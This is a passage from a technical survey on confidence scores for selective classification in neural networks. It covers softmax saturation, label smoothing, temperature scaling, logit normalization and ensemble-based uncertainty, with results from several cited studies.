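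The maximum logit can't be computed from the softmax outputs. Adding 5 to every logit of an input raises its maximum logit by 5 but leaves its softmax outputs unchanged. Standard training uses only the softmax outputs, so it doesn't determine this offset, which may vary from one input to the next. Researchers proposed the maximum logit mainly for out-of-distribution detection. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that it did worse than softmax response at finding mistakes.

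None of the other scores is best in every case. Kuboyama compared softmax response, negative entropy and the softmax margin on two networks, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100. Each score had the best AUGRC in at least one of the four comparisons.

### When confident outputs round to 1

Softmax response can also lose its ranking through plain arithmetic. Dividing the softmax formula through by $e^{z_1}$ gives

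$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{-(z_1 - z_j)}.$$

When the top logit is far ahead of the rest, $S$ is tiny and $p_1$ is just below 1. In standard 32-bit precision, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so the computer rounds $p_1$ to exactly 1 once the top logit leads by about 17. The threshold is about 8 in 16-bit precision and about 37 in 64-bit precision. All inputs with larger leads get the same score, however different their logits are.

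Jaeger and colleagues came across this when they stored logits in 16-bit precision to save disk space and saw softmax response get worse. Going back to 32 bits, the default in most software, didn't fully solve the problem. It was most severe for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. These are the results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10:

| Precision | Outputs affected by rounding | Failure AUROC | AURC |
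|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.0010 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 0.0035 |
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 0.0076 |

This network classified 98.8% of the photographs correctly and was extremely confident about most of them, which is why so many outputs tied. A convolutional network with 94.4% accuracy had a failure AUROC of 93.7% at both 64 and 32 bits, and 92.0% at 16 bits. The fault therefore affects accurate, confident networks most. Any study that ran softmax response on a vision transformer at default precision may have underestimated this baseline and made competing scores look better by comparison.

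Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit precision before applying the softmax function, or first dividing them by a constant. A third option is to sort inputs by $S$ from smallest to largest. This gives the softmax-response order because, by the formula above, $p_1$ falls as $S$ rises, and very small values of $S$ don't round to the same number. All three options require the logits, so none of them works if only the rounded softmax response was saved.

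*One Score, Two Decisions* describes a related problem in LIRICAL, a tool for diagnosing rare diseases. LIRICAL reports a likelihood ratio and a probability for each candidate disease, and the two always put the diseases in the same order. But the margin between the top two candidates was better than the top score alone by 0.056 when computed from likelihood ratios, and worse by 0.281 when computed from probabilities. The likelihood ratios go beyond $10^{29}$, so the top probability was at the upper end of its range in 79.8% of cases, and in 28.0% the gap between the top two was numerically zero. The study attributes the whole effect to this saturation. The choice of scale matters for a margin because an increasing rescaling can change the order of differences between scores, even though it preserves the order of the scores themselves.

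### Accurate networks that rank their errors badly

Some networks rank their errors badly at any precision. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries, all with softmax response as the score. ViT-L/16-384, a vision transformer, ranked its errors best, with a failure AUROC of 88.5%. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, the network from the earlier examples whose selective risk never falls to 5%, ranked its errors worst. It classifies about 86% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but Cattelan and Silva later measured its failure AUROC at only 77.3%.

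Size and accuracy don't explain the difference. The larger and more accurate DLA networks had better AUROC, but in the XCiT family AUROC got worse with size. Network type doesn't fully explain it either. Only vision transformers had more than 30% coverage at 99% accuracy, but vision transformers trained with other recipes did no better than ordinary networks. Pretraining on a huge amount of data didn't guarantee the best AUROC. Plex L, a large vision transformer pretrained on four billion images, with good uncertainty estimates as an explicit aim, had an AUROC of 87.7%, lower than that of eighteen vision transformers trained on a much smaller dataset.

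Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in only one training technique. Distillation, which trains a student network to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, gave the largest median improvement and almost always raised AUROC. It helped even when the teacher was much worse at ranking its own errors than the trained student was. The researchers could not explain why, nor could they identify what the best vision transformers had in common.

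### Label smoothing and mixup

Later work found that one training technique, label smoothing, clearly makes these scores worse at detecting mistakes. Normally the training target is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. With $K$ classes, label smoothing of strength $\alpha$ changes these targets to $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and $\alpha/K$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the true class gets 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. Label smoothing often improves accuracy a little, and many ImageNet training recipes include it by default.

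Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks from scratch and varied only the smoothing strength $\alpha$. They tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Smoothing made selective classification worse for all three, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. The smoothed networks had a slightly lower risk near full coverage, but a higher risk as coverage dropped. For a target of 1% error on ImageNet, every smoothed network had a coverage close to zero. In one street scene, a smoothed and an unsmoothed network both mistook part of the sidewalk for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident.

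Label smoothing would not harm the ranking of inputs by confidence if the network fit the smoothed targets perfectly. For a predicted class with true probability $q$, such a network outputs $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha/K$, which increases with $q$. Xia and colleagues argue that the harm comes from inputs that the network fits imperfectly, and they explain it through the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the logits.

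1. With the usual training loss, the gradient for the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is the target. A positive gradient lowers the logit.
2. Smoothing changes only the targets. If the predicted class is the true one, its target falls by $\alpha(1 - 1/K)$, so its logit gets an extra push downwards of that size.
3. If the predicted class is wrong, its target rises by $\alpha/K$, so its logit gets a small push upwards.
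4. For predictions that are wrong with probability $P_{\text{error}}$, the average extra push downwards is therefore

$$\alpha\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \tfrac{1}{K}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, this suppression of the top logit is 0.0999 for a prediction that is certain to be right, 0.0499 for one with a 50% chance of being right, and 0.0099 for one with a 10% chance. Smoothing therefore suppresses the top logit more when the prediction is more likely to be right.

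Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several training techniques that researchers recommend for improving calibration. Besides label smoothing, these included mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right with confidence. Their failure AUROC on CIFAR-10, with softmax response as the score, was:

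| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.8% | 86.9% | 81.9% | 90.7% |
| WideResNet | 93.2% | 91.2% | 85.3% | 91.9% |
| DenseNet | 92.9% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 91.3% |

Ordinary training ranked first in every row. Lower accuracy does not explain the difference, at least for label smoothing on ResNet-110, because AURC rose from 0.0099 to 0.0245 while the part of it that depends only on the number of errors stayed at about 0.002.

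In the same results, a threshold that accepts 95% of ResNet-110's correct predictions also accepts 45.0% of its errors after ordinary training, 44.8% after label smoothing and 41.2% after mixup. The softened labels do no harm at this lenient threshold, which suggests that they worsen the ranking among errors with very high confidence scores. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that smoothed networks fall behind as coverage drops.

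Mixup and label smoothing both soften the training labels. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that blending only the images, without the labels, did not improve calibration as much, so the softened labels account for a good part of mixup's effect. Zhu and colleagues explain why better calibration can come with worse ranking. Calibration compares average confidence with accuracy, so an overconfident network becomes better calibrated if its confidence falls equally on right and wrong predictions. If confidence falls more on the right ones, the average can still match the accuracy, but the scores of right and wrong predictions overlap more than before.

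Distillation also trains on soft labels but improves the ranking, so soft labels alone can't fully explain why label smoothing makes it worse. The difference may be that a teacher's labels are softer for ambiguous images than for clear ones, whereas label smoothing softens every label by the same amount.

### Temperature scaling

Retraining a large network without label smoothing is expensive, so it is worth asking whether a different score can recover the ranking from the existing logits. The simplest repair is temperature scaling. It takes three steps:

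1. Divide all logits by a positive constant $T$, the temperature.
2. Apply the softmax function and take the largest output.
3. Choose the $T$ that gives the best result on held-out labelled data.

A temperature below 1 makes the outputs more extreme, and one above 1 makes them more even. Neither changes the predicted class. With two classes, the ranking of inputs also stays the same, but with more classes it can change, as it does for the pair of images from earlier. At $T = 0.5$, the softmax outputs are proportional to the squares of the original ones. The top output becomes $0.36/0.5122 = 0.70$ for the first image and $0.3025/0.4038 = 0.75$ for the second, so the second image overtakes the first.

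The general formula shows what the temperature controls:

$$p_1(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T} + \sum_{j \ge 3} e^{-(z_1 - z_j)/T}}.$$

Lowering $T$ gradually reduces the influence of the unlikely classes, and raising it increases their influence. As $T$ shrinks, the runner-up's term dominates all the later ones, and the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. Temperature doesn't change the rankings by maximum logit or logit margin, because dividing those scores by a constant leaves their order unchanged.

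Practitioners usually choose $T$ by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, because they usually want calibration. Galil and colleagues found that this also improved the confidence ranking of predictions for most of their 523 networks. The networks that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a fitted temperature above 1 tended to get worse. This matches the formula, since a temperature above 1 gives more weight to the tail, even though it may correctly adjust for overconfidence on average.

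Cattelan and Silva instead choose $T$ to minimize AURC, the quantity they want to improve. They try every value from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01, and the best value is generally below 1. Since $T = 1$ is among the candidates, with enough held-out data this can't do worse than plain softmax response. The choice of objective makes a large difference. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, softmax response had a normalized AURC of 0.440. Choosing the temperature by log-likelihood lowered it to 0.351, and choosing it by AURC lowered it to 0.196.

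### Logit normalization

The repair that worked best in Cattelan and Silva's study doesn't use the softmax function at all. For each input:

1. Subtract the average logit from every logit, giving centred logits $c_k = z_k - \frac1K\sum_j z_j$.
2. Compute their $p$-norm, $\lVert c \rVert_p = \left(\sum_k |c_k|^p\right)^{1/p}$. (The $p$ without a subscript is a setting of the method, not a probability.)
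3. Use $c_1 / \lVert c \rVert_p$ as the confidence score.

The user then picks $p$ by computing AURC on held-out data for a few whole numbers up to 10, and goes back to softmax response if none improves on it. Centring also removes the unknown offset that makes the raw maximum logit unreliable. The logarithms of the softmax outputs differ from the logits only by such an offset, so the method works even if only the softmax outputs are available.

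In a hypothetical example, a network with 1,000 classes classifies two photographs. For photograph A, the top logit is 8 and all the others are 0. For photograph B, the top logit is also 8, the second-highest is 6.5 and all the others are −3.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.749 | 0.807 |
| Softmax response, $T = 0.5$ | 0.9999 | 0.953 |
| Logit margin | 8 | 1.5 |
| Normalized maximum logit, $p = 5$ | 1.000 | 0.925 |

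No other class comes close to A's predicted class, but A gets the lower softmax response because the other 999 classes, each very unlikely, together hold a quarter of the probability. If A really has a one-in-four chance of belonging to one of those classes, softmax response is right to rank it lower. If that quarter is only a by-product of training the network to keep some probability on every class, the other three scores give the better ranking. Cattelan and Silva found a similar pattern in EfficientNet-B3, where the classes ranked 100th and below together had twice the second-ranked class's weight in the softmax formula. After tuning, this fell to 0.5% of the second-ranked class's weight with temperature scaling and 2.4% with normalization.

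The two repairs are close relatives. Rewriting the formula for temperature scaling gives

$$p_1(T) = \left(\frac{e^{z_1}}{\lVert e^{z} \rVert_{1/T}}\right)^{1/T},$$

where $e^z$ is the list of exponentials of the logits. The outer power doesn't affect the order. Temperature scaling is therefore the same kind of normalization, with $p = 1/T$, applied to the exponentials of the logits instead of the logits themselves. Cattelan and Silva see an advantage in leaving out the exponential. Most centred logits are near zero and drop out of the $p$-norm almost completely, even at a moderate $p$. Temperature scaling needs a very low $T$ to get rid of them, and may then discard plausible rivals as well.

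### What the repairs did for 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tried these scores on 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They used 5,000 labelled photographs for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives the normalized AURC for two very different networks.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.440 | 0.184 |
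| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.190 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Negative Gini index | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Softmax response, $T$ chosen by log-likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax response, $T$ chosen by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Normalized maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalization reduced normalized AURC by 62% and raised failure AUROC from 77.3% to 87.4%. The plain logit margin achieved most of this improvement without any tuning. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, no score beat softmax response, and both the logit margin and normalization did worse. For this reason, Cattelan and Silva include a fallback to softmax response.

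Of the 84 networks, 58 improved by more than 0.01. The best repairs all helped the same networks by similar amounts, as one would expect if they all reduce the tail's influence. Before the repair, some networks were more accurate than others but worse at selective classification. Afterwards, ranking the networks by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

On ImageNet, normalization came close to its best result when tuned on fewer than 500 labeled photographs, or less than one for every two classes. Fixing $p$ at 5 or 6 for every network gave about 99% of the average improvement from choosing it separately for each, while $p = 2$ gave less than a quarter. The labels mainly help decide whether to use normalization at all.

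The improvement also carried over to somewhat different photographs. A ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate on the original test set but 69.8% accurate on ImageNetV2, a newer set collected by following the original procedure. To get back to 80.8% accuracy on ImageNetV2, a user of softmax response could accept the network's predictions for 76.2% of the photographs. With normalization, tuned only on the original data, the user could accept 78.7%.

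Cattelan and Silva found that the networks normalization improved tended to be underconfident, although they had expected it to work by correcting overconfidence. Networks that gave many predictions a softmax response near 1 usually ranked their errors well already. Label smoothing and mixup were plausible causes of the poor ranking, since both train a network to be less confident. Controlled experiments by Xia and colleagues strengthen the case against label smoothing, because normalization largely undid the damage from it. Many of the networks that ranked their errors poorly in both large studies also came from training recipes that use label smoothing. Xia and colleagues explain why normalization works slightly differently: smoothing leaves the top logit too high on likely errors compared with likely successes, and normalization compensates by reducing confidence as the top logit grows.

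*One Score, Two Decisions* objects that the repair depends on labelled data and offers no way to tell in advance which network needs it. That is true if one wants a reliable test, but the link with underconfidence provides a clue that needs no labels. A user can count the predictions with a softmax response above 0.999. If there are few, or if the network was trained with label smoothing, the repair is worth trying.

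A score can rank predictions better without giving accurate probabilities. Cattelan and Silva measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence. The error was 0.131 for plain softmax response, 0.030 with a temperature chosen by log-likelihood, and 0.104 with one chosen by AURC. A user who needs both a good ranking and accurate probabilities can calibrate the repaired score with a strictly increasing rescaling, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

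### Why studies disagree about temperature scaling

Galil and colleagues report that temperature scaling greatly improves ranking, but *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* found a negligible improvement. Rabanser and Papernot, who broke down the gap between a real network's ranking and a perfect one by cause, also found that temperature scaling barely narrows it.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of networks. Galil and colleagues, like Cattelan and Silva, downloaded pretrained ImageNet classifiers, many of which get their accuracy from training with softened labels. Classifiers trained this way have a specific fault that a low temperature can correct. Zhu and colleagues trained their own networks, with unsoftened labels in the baseline, and found that temperature scaling could not improve failure prediction. It did not help VGG16 either. Rabanser and Papernot found a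 small effect, which is normal for networks without the fault.

The benefit of temperature scaling also depends on how the temperature is chosen. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the usual method, which chooses the temperature by log-likelihood, achieved little more than a third of the possible improvement. A study that uses temperature scaling only for calibration will underestimate how much it can improve ranking.

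The studies also measure improvement from different baselines. Rescaling the logits can bring a network that ranks badly up to the level of a good one, but even the good ones are far from perfect. After the best repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL still had a normalized AURC of 0.169, where a perfect ranking would have 0. ViT-L/16-384, the best ranker among the 523 networks, had 0.147 with plain softmax response, and no repair improved it noticeably.

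## Scores from several networks or several passes

A network's confidence in a prediction depends partly on chance. Training uses random initial weights and a random order of examples, so two networks trained the same way differ on individual inputs. In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) compared 100 image classifiers that differed only in their random start. The probability they gave to the true class varied widely for one photograph of an automobile, and much less for one of a deer. A user with a single network sees only one of those 100 values and cannot calculate the others from its logits. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout average out some of this variation, but they require more computation.

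### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles as a source of uncertainty estimates in 2017. The method has three steps:

1. Train $M$ networks with the same architecture on the same data. Each gets its own random start and its own random order of examples.
2. At test time, run the input through all $M$ networks. Network $m$ gives the softmax output $p^{(m)}$.
3. Average the outputs, $\bar p_k = \frac1M \sum_m p^{(m)}_k$, and predict the class with the largest average.

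Most of the studies below use three to eight members. Training, storage and test-time computation all grow in proportion to $M$, although the networks can train in parallel because none depends on another. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) measured running time and storage for BERT-base, a language model of moderate size, in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. One network took 3.1 milliseconds per input. Eight networks took eight times as long when run one after another, and had eight times as many parameters to store.

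The logits can be averaged instead, but *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) notes that averaging the probabilities is far more common. The choice can change the score considerably. If three members give a class probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.15, the average probability is 0.71. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax function gives 0.92, because the extreme logits of the first two members outweigh the third member's.

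### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at every step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one of them. Normally all the units are on at test time. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on and running each input through the network several times. Each pass switches off different units, so the outputs vary, and the user treats them like the outputs of separate ensemble members. Gal and Ghahramani justified this as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, which weights every possible network by how plausible the training data makes it.

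Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run and one stored network, but ten passes take ten times the computation of one. Randomly switching off units can also make the predictions less accurate. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on four image datasets, with a dropout rate of 5% and ten passes. The averaged predictions were less accurate than those of an ordinary single network on all four. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 25.9% on Oxford Pets, a set of photographs of 37 breeds, for which they deliberately kept training short.

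Papers use the name "Monte Carlo dropout" for different confidence scores. *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (Ding, Cao and Luo, 2023) describes the score as the negative variance of the largest softmax output across passes. Other studies take the largest averaged probability. The first score depends only on how much the passes differ, so a poor result for it is weak evidence about the second.

### Four scores from the same outputs

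Write $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ for the entropy of a softmax output. There are four common scores for an ensemble or a set of dropout passes:

- The averaged response, $\max_k \bar p_k$, is the softmax response of the averaged output.
- Predictive entropy, $H[\bar p]$, is the entropy of the averaged output.
- Expected entropy, $\frac1M \sum_m H[p^{(m)}]$, is the average of the members' own entropies.
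- Mutual information, $H[\bar p] - \frac1M \sum_m H[p^{(m)}]$, is the difference between the two entropies. It is zero when all members give the same output and grows as they disagree.

The last three scores measure uncertainty, so the user accepts the inputs with the lowest values. Papers often call expected entropy the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data that more training examples would not remove. They call mutual information the epistemic part, which comes from the model's limited knowledge.

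Suppose three ensemble members classify two images into two classes. On image 1, all three give class 1 a probability of 0.70. On image 2, their probabilities for class 1 are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.15.

| Score | Image 1 | Image 2 | Ranked as more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged response | 0.70 | 0.71 | image 2, narrowly |
| Predictive entropy | 0.611 | 0.602 | image 2, narrowly |
| Expected entropy | 0.611 | 0.178 | image 2, by far |
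| Mutual information | 0 | 0.424 | image 1, by far |

With two classes, predictive entropy always gives the same ranking as the averaged response. Expected entropy puts image 2 far ahead because two of the three members are almost certain about it, but it doesn't reflect the third member's disagreement with them. Mutual information measures only how much the members disagree, so it puts image 1 far ahead, where they agree but are all unsure.

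### Why disagreement misses ordinary errors

If the averaged probabilities are accurate, the prediction is wrong for 30% of images like the first and 29% of images like the second. The second image therefore has a slightly lower risk of error, despite its much higher mutual information.

Ranking by mutual information can put an uncertain prediction ahead of a much more confident one. If every member gives 0.55 for an image, the mutual information is zero, the best possible value, even though the prediction is little better than a coin toss. If the members give 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80 for another image, the averaged response is 0.93, but the mutual information is 0.058, so this image ranks below the first.

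An identity that Abe and colleagues use helps to explain what disagreement does measure. Take the version of the Brier score that sums the squared differences over all classes, and measure disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities, also summed over classes. Then, for every input,

$$\text{average Brier score of the members} = \text{Brier score of the ensemble} + \text{variance}.$$

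(The paper prints the difference with its sign reversed.) On image 2 the variance is 0.314. If class 1 is correct, the members' average score is 0.482 and the ensemble's score is 0.168. If class 2 is correct, the scores are 1.322 and 1.008. Averaging improves the score by 0.314 in both cases, so the variance equals the benefit of averaging on that input whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Turkoglu and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on CIFAR-100. They tested a deep ensemble of four networks and a singular value ensemble, a substitute that needs fewer resources and is described below. The table gives the accuracy among accepted predictions.

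| Coverage | Deep, averaged response | Deep, mutual information | Singular value, averaged response | Singular value, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 89.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 70% | 97.1% | 95.4% | 96.9% | 95.1% |
| AURC | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.035 |

Each ensemble makes the same predictions under both scores, so the difference comes entirely from how the scores rank those predictions. At 70% coverage, 4.6% of the deep ensemble's accepted predictions are wrong with mutual information and 2.9% with the averaged response. The results come from a single training run, but both ensembles show the same pattern at every coverage level. The researchers' explanation is that mutual information measures only gaps in the model's knowledge, while ordinary errors also come from ambiguous inputs.

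They add that mutual information is the more informative score for out-of-distribution detection, but their results only partly support this. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the out-of-distribution inputs, switching from predictive entropy to mutual information raised the deep ensemble's AUROC from 81.9% to 82.5% but lowered the singular value ensemble's from 83.9% to 82.7%.

More disagreement among members doesn't mean an ensemble is better. When Turkoglu and colleagues started the members of a singular value ensemble further apart, mutual information, which measures this disagreement, rose from 0.039 to 0.106 on a flower dataset, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 76.3%.

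### Where averaging helps

Disagreement ranks errors poorly by itself, but it is where an ensemble's improvement comes from. Ding and colleagues sorted the test inputs of six datasets, three of images and three of text, by how far the members' outputs lay from their average. They then used the ensemble only for the half with the most disagreement and a single member for the rest. The resulting risk-coverage curve almost coincided with that of the full ensemble. Using the ensemble only for the other half gave almost the same curve as a single member. (This doesn't save any computation, since the user has to run all the members to find out where they disagree.)

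They also proved, under some assumptions, that the ensemble has a lower selective risk than a single member over a range of strict thresholds. They divided inputs into definite ones, on which all members give identical outputs, and ambiguous ones, on which the outputs vary. They assumed that a member is sometimes almost certain about inputs of both kinds, and that its near-certain predictions are wrong more often on the ambiguous ones.

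The argument starts from simple arithmetic. For the averaged probability of a class to reach a threshold $t$, every member must give that class at least

$$1 - M(1 - t),$$

since the other members can contribute at most 1 each. With five members and a threshold of 0.99, none can be below 0.95. On an ambiguous input, one network may reach 0.99 by chance, but all five are unlikely to come so close at once. Ding and colleagues show that the chance is at most a constant times $(1-t)^M$. Halving the distance between the threshold and 1 thus reduces this limit by a factor of 32 for five members. For a single member the chance only roughly halves. Definite inputs keep the same scores as before, so they make up a growing share of what the user accepts as the threshold rises.

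This improvement comes from ranking. The proof assumes that every ambiguous prediction the ensemble accepts is wrong, so it would hold even if averaging never corrected an error. But the proof applies only to strict thresholds, and real inputs don't divide neatly into the two kinds.

### Better ranking or fewer errors?

An ensemble usually also makes fewer errors than a single network. In Turkoglu and colleagues' main CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy was 82.1% for a single network and 85.4% for a deep ensemble of four. Higher accuracy alone can lower the AURC, and a user who only wants fewer errors could train one larger network instead.

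Abe and colleagues argue that the larger network offers the same benefits. A popular explanation of why ensembles express uncertainty well is that members trained on the same data should agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones. To test this, Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and evaluated them on the original test sets and on shifted ones, such as newly collected or artificially corrupted photographs.

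The ensemble members disagreed more on the shifted photographs, but their individual predictions were also more uncertain there. The researchers therefore compared original and shifted photographs with the same average member uncertainty. The expected disagreement on the two sets differed by at most a few percentage points or by too little to be statistically significant. On these datasets, the extra disagreement under shift added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

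They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s (a common image network) with a single wider network on CIFAR-10. The two had nearly the same Brier score and improved on a single ResNet-18 by similar amounts on the same photographs. Ensembles also had no special robustness to shift. Their accuracy and calibration on shifted data were about what one would expect from a single network with the same results on ordinary data.

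These results count against the idea that an ensemble captures a kind of uncertainty that no single network can. They don't settle whether ensembles rank errors better, because the Brier score measures more than ranking.

### Splitting the gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot study what separates a real classifier's ranking of its predictions from a perfect one. At coverage $c$, the gap $\Delta(c)$ is the best accuracy that any ranking of those predictions could reach, minus the accuracy the classifier reaches. The area under $\Delta(c)$ is the excess AURC.

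Let $q(x)$ again be the true probability that the prediction on input $x$ is right. Let $A$ be the set of inputs the user accepts, and let $A^*$ be the equally large set with the highest values of $q$, which Chow's rule would accept. Then

$$\Delta(c) = \big(\text{best accuracy} - E[q \mid A^*]\big) + \big(E[q \mid A^*] - E[q \mid A]\big).$$

The second bracket is the ranking error. A better score for the same predictions can remove only this part, because the first bracket remains even if the score orders the inputs perfectly by $q$.

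Chow's example with two overlapping classes shows how large the first part can be. The classifier is right on 87.5% of inputs, so a perfect ranking has no errors at 87.5% coverage. At the same coverage, ranking by the true probabilities accepts all the clear inputs and two-thirds of those in the overlap, where one prediction in three is wrong. This gives a selective risk of 9.5%. The gap comes entirely from the overlap of the classes, and the ranking error is zero.

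Rabanser and Papernot give an upper limit for the gap with five terms:

- Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs.
- Model limits are how far the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs.
- Ranking error is the second bracket above.
- Sampling error comes from measuring on a finite test set. Its limit halves when the test set becomes four times as large.
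- The remaining term covers distribution shift and practical faults such as incomplete training.

(Their formula for model limits compares $q$ with the probability of class 1, which would penalise correct predictions of the other class. The description in words is the one that makes sense.)

The terms overlap, so they are not shares of the gap. Label noise and model limits together account for every accepted error, and the gap can't be larger than the selective risk. These two terms are therefore enough to cover the gap, and the ranking error counts some of the same errors again. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that the terms interact, because a more capable network often ranks better.

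Their experiments vary one source at a time. Accuracy at a given coverage fell when they tested on the CIFAR photographs whose labels people disagreed about most. It also fell further below the best possible level as they corrupted photographs more heavily with blur, fog and similar effects. The same happened when a cancer detector trained on tissue images from some hospitals classified images from another.

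### Five networks against one

To study ranking error, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network with two convolutional layers, a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. For each, they compared plain softmax response, temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (a learned-score method that adds an "abstain" class) and an ensemble of five networks. Temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the excess AURC largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced it slightly, and the ensembles reduced it most.

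They found the same pattern on StanfordCars, a set of car photographs in 196 classes. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser's thesis, gives these values of the excess AURC:

| Network | Softmax response | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.159 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
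| WideResNet-50 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

(For self-adaptive training, the thesis prints 0.26 and 0.23 in the last two rows. These are almost certainly misprints, since the text says that the method reduced the gap.)

The ensemble lowered the excess AURC by 10% for the small network, 27% for ResNet-18 and 23% for WideResNet-50. Better calibration doesn't explain this, because temperature scaling lowered the small network's expected calibration error as much as the ensemble did, from 0.110 to 0.025, without reducing the excess AURC. On CIFAR-10, where there was little room to improve, the ensemble of ResNet-18s lowered the excess AURC from 0.004 to 0.002.

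Rabanser and Papernot conclude that ensembles help by reordering the predictions. The excess AURC can't establish that, because it also falls when a classifier makes fewer errors. If ranking quality as measured by the normalized AURC stays the same, the excess AURC is proportional to $-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$, where $e$ is the error rate. Raising accuracy from 82.1% to 85.4%, as Turkoglu and colleagues' ensemble did on CIFAR-100, would then lower the excess AURC by 17%. Such an accuracy gain could account for much of the reduction in the table.

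In a second, more direct test of the scores, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small extra network to predict, from a ResNet-18 classifier's internal features, whether the classifier was wrong about an image. They tracked during training how much lower the squared error of these predictions was than that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, this advantage stayed near zero for every method. On CIFAR-100, it grew large for softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On StanfordCars, it stayed consistently near zero only for the ensemble.

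The extra network could thus extract information about errors that a single network's softmax response didn't capture, but it added little to the ensemble's score. Squared error depends on calibration as well as ranking, so this doesn't test ranking alone. However, temperature scaling would have corrected any general overconfidence, and the advantage was still large with it.

The StanfordCars results are also relevant to Abe and colleagues' argument. Replacing the small network with one ResNet-18 reduced the excess AURC from 0.176 to 0.030, far more than ensembling five small networks, which only reduced it to 0.159. But the ensemble of ResNet-18s, at 0.022, did better than one WideResNet-50, at 0.026. A larger network can replace an ensemble when the original network is too weak for the task, but it won't always match the ensemble when the original network is already good.

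Together with Ding and colleagues' proof, this suggests that ensembles improve the ranking as well as the predictions, though the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from each. A cleaner test would keep one member's predictions and score each by the ensemble's average probability for the predicted class. The errors would then stay the same, so any change in AURC or failure AUROC would come from the ranking.

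### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods try to get an ensemble's benefits without training and storing many full networks. Most of them still need one pass per member.

The simplest alternative to training several networks is to save copies of one network, called checkpoints, at several points in its training run and combine their outputs. Turkoglu and colleagues cite results for LLaMA-2-7B, a language model, on multiple-choice science questions. Three checkpoints reached 85.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 9.8%, which matched three separately trained networks (85.8% and 9.9%) and improved on a single network (84.7% and 13.4%). Neither accuracy nor calibration error measures how well confidence scores rank correct answers above mistakes.

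Other methods let the members share most of their weights. In a LoRA ensemble, all members use the same frozen pretrained network, and each adds its own small trainable matrices to it. Turkoglu and colleagues' singular value ensemble shares even more. It works as follows:

1. Factor each weight matrix of the pretrained network as $W = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are fixed directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which set how strongly each direction contributes.
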